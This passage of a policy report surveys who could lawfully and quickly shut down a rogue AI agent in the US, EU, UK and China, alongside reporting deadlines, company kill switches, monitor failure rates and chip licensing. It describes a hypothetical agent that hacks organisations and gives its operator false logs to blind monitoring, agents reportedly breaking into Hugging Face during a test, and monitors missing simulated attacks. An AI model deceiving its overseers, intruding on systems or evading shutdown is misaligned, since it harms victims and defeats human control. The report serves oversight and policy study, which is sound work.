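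### Who can order a shutdown in the United States

A shutdown is usually faster when a company acts voluntarily than when it is forced to. A cloud company can suspend a customer under its terms of service within minutes, and a network provider can often do the same.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped control. If the companies involved won't act, the realistic route is through the courts. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day, without hearing the other side, if waiting would cause irreparable harm. The order can last for up to 14 days before it needs renewal. In the GameOver Zeus case, prosecutors obtained civil orders two days before the main operation, but they already knew the botnet in detail. Investigators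 who had only just found a server would have much less evidence to show a judge.

Existing US emergency powers are poorly suited to switching off an AI system. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close facilities for wire communication, but only after proclaiming a war or the threat of one, and it is unclear how far this power applies to the internet. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, can order civilian government agencies to disconnect equipment, and in January 2024 it gave them 48 hours to disconnect a vulnerable remote-access product, but it has no such power over private companies. Federal emergency powers over electricity are meant to keep the grid working, and they probably do not allow officials to cut off one customer for another reason.

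Colgan and colleagues give the example of an agent that a mid-sized firm runs in rented datacentre space. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations and gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing. The model's developer licensed it to the firm and has no control over the agent or its hardware. Investigators could identify the building, but cutting its grid connection might not stop the agent, because backup power could keep the hardware running. In two recent events, datacentres kept running on backup power after losing the grid. A shutdown order would therefore also have to cover the generators and batteries.

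Disconnecting the building's network would stop the agent from copying itself elsewhere, but only if officials reached every company that supplied a connection. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can move faster than officials can detect it and issue an order.

### Powers in the EU, the United Kingdom and China

In the EU, national police and judges can order a particular server switched off under their own country's criminal law, but no EU body has a general power to do so. Dutch police, for example, can enter a suspect's computer remotely with a judge's permission and make data on it inaccessible. An urgent national order can take effect within hours if the datacentre cooperates.

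Since August 2026, the EU AI Act has allowed the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and to fine a provider that doesn't comply. The Act also lets national authorities order a company to withdraw a dangerous AI system within at most 15 working days. These powers could stop a company from offering a model, but would do little about someone running a stolen copy.

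British ministers can direct the communications regulator, Ofcom, to suspend or restrict a network provider for reasons of public safety or national security. In a serious emergency, they can also make temporary regulations without waiting for a vote in Parliament, but these lapse within seven days of being put before Parliament unless it approves them. Neither power was designed for AI, and it isn't clear how quickly ministers could use either one against a single server.

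The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, still a proposal in September 2026, would make larger datacentres report to Ofcom, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026). Part 4 of the bill would also let ministers give directions in the interests of national security, as Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* explains.

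Some parliamentarians wanted an explicit shutdown power. ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment* gives the text of a proposal to let ministers shut down datacentres, or AI systems in them, in an "AI security or operational emergency". Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government rejected the idea because dangerous models would still be available or under development abroad, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). That is a good argument against trying to suppress a model by closing British datacentres, but a poor one against a power to stop a particular agent that is attacking people from a British server.

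China's government has the broadest powers of the four. Its Cybersecurity Law allows temporary limits on communications across a whole region during a major security incident, if the State Council (the national cabinet) approves. State-owned companies run the main networks, so such an order could probably take effect within hours. After riots in Xinjiang in July 2009, the authorities cut the region off from most of the internet for about ten months. This shows that China can disconnect a region, though with severe disruption. It isn't evidence that the authorities could find one server there, and China's long search for cryptocurrency mines suggests that finding the machines would be harder than disconnecting the region.

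### When the host is abroad

A government may have some control over a server in another country. An American court can order an American cloud company to suspend an account even if the server is in Ireland, although the order might conflict with Irish law. If a foreign company runs the server, investigators normally need cooperation from that company or its government.

Formal requests between countries are slow. Between most EU countries, authorities have 30 days to decide on a request for evidence and another 90 to carry it out. They should decide on urgent requests to preserve evidence within 24 hours where possible. Members of the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, keep a contact point open around the clock for urgent requests, but China and Russia are not members. The convention provides for the rapid preservation of data but contains no general duty to switch off a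 machine.

If the other government refuses, domestic network providers can block the server's IP address, but the agent may be able to get around the block through a proxy. A government could also disable the server by hacking it. US Cyber Command reportedly cut off internet access for the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran online influence campaigns, around the 2018 midterm elections. The country that hosts the server might treat such an operation as an attack. Participants in RAND's exercise wanted a private channel to China set up in advance for this kind of crisis.

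### Proposed shutdown powers in the United States

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the House of Representatives. A Democrat and a Republican introduced it on 23 July, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). The bill would require large AI companies to be able to suspend individual accounts, stop a model from running and shut it down completely.

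After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these controls. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and its activity records, which would help investigators trace what an agent had done.

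The bill leaves large gaps for tracing. It covers companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from a model that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, unless the Secretary changes these definitions. The mid-sized firm in Colgan and colleagues' example would probably be exempt. The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke into Hugging Face, so a company might argue that a similar intrusion is excluded too. An order to an AI company also has no effect on an open-weight model running on someone else's computer.

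Other proposals had made little progress by the autumn of 2026. Senator John Kennedy tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026), but Senator Rand Paul blocked it on 16 September (Touchberry, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, 2026). A separate Senate draft would have let the federal government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

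Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers haven't made clear who would give the order, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes the House bill outright. One serious risk is that an attacker could hack a remote shutdown control and switch off AI systems that hospitals or power companies relied on.

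Colgan and colleagues object, more practically, that the proposals settle who should decide but not how to carry out the decision. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) lists what officials would have to find out before giving an order: where the incident originates, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to check that it worked. Finding where the incident originates is the tracing problem, which a new shutdown power wouldn't solve.

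### Incident-reporting deadlines

Reporting rules can speed up attribution by sending the operator's and the victim's evidence to the same office, which could then compare the times, addresses and stolen credentials.

California and New York have the main American laws. Britain's cyber bill would require a first notice within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The last column of the table shows how much a population of copies that doubled every week would grow during the main reporting period.

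| Rule | Status | Main deadline | Growth by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | 15 days | 4.4 times |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | 72 hours | 1.3 times |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary | 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches, including stolen weights | 1.6 times |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Proposal | 24 hours for the first notice | 1.1 times |
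| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposal | 15 days | 4.4 times |

California also requires a company to warn the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI told Services Australia about the breach 29 days after documenting it. A 15-day deadline would have brought that forward by two weeks, and a 72-hour deadline by nearly four. Neither would have helped OpenAI find the breach sooner, because both periods begin only when the company discovers an incident. A strict deadline could even discourage a company from looking for incidents.

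The state laws may also miss many such cases. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a case where an agent only reads files on a government website might not qualify. Reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which has no duty to warn a victim in Australia. A report must include the date and a short description, but not the IP addresses, account names or credentials that would help match it to a victim's logs. Requiring those details would probably help investigators more than shortening the deadline from 15 days to three.

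### Company shutdown procedures

AI companies can act long before any report reaches a government. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that OpenAI changed its procedure after the Hugging Face intrusion. An AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Responders must then pause the activity unless they find within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI wants shutdown to eventually be fully automatic for severe problems.

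In June, on-call staff let the test continue after the first alert. Under the new rule, they would have to stop it unless they could show it was harmless.

Half an hour is still long enough for agents to carry out about 80 actions at the average pace of the Hugging Face intrusion. Responders could also become too quick to dismiss alerts if false alarms are frequent. If a monitor checked a million tasks a day and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, staff would have 100 false alarms to investigate every day. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it is easier to design a monitor that catches a known incident than one that catches future ones.

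In a published test of how much its monitoring misses, Anthropic ran its monitor ten times on each of 40 attacks simulated for the test. The monitor missed 20 attacks in all ten runs, caught only eight in all ten, and caught the other 12 in some runs but not others. Running the monitor again would help with those 12, but probably not with the 20. METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several new weaknesses, some of which have since been patched.

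Businesses that use agents can buy similar controls. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells Agent Kill Switch, which can stop a single request, an agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials the agent needs. The company says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That may be true of credentials the product manages, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face used credentials that other people had exposed online.

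### Chip operating licences

Barnett and colleagues write that authorities must know where AI hardware is to inspect it or shut it down. Operating licences for chips would be a partial exception. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced AI chips should work only with a valid authorisation. In one version, each chip would regularly receive a temporary, digitally signed licence. If the licence expired, the chip would stop working or slow down, even if nobody knew where it was.

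The length of the licences would determine how long a hidden chip kept running after the authority stopped renewing them. If licences lasted 30 days and expired at evenly spread times, the average would be 15 days. Daily licences would reduce that to 12 hours, but a one-day failure of the licensing system could then stop every chip that depended on it.

The authority would also have to know which licences to refuse. It could refuse to renew licences for smuggled chips or for owners who failed an inspection. But if a rogue agent was running on a rented server, the cloud company would keep renewing that server's licences in good faith. Investigators would first have to trace the agent to the right customer or machine, and once they had, the cloud company could simply switch it off.

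Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to get around them. The countries that make advanced chips would have to cooperate, or buyers could choose chips without the mechanism. Foreign buyers might avoid chips with the mechanism even then, given China's suspicions about remote shutdown features in Nvidia's chips. Whoever controlled the licensing keys could disable a large part of the world's AI computing, which would make the keys a target for thieves and hostile governments. Licences would probably not cover most gaming cards, and they would not cover the millions of AI chips already in use unless the chips' makers could add the mechanism through a software update.
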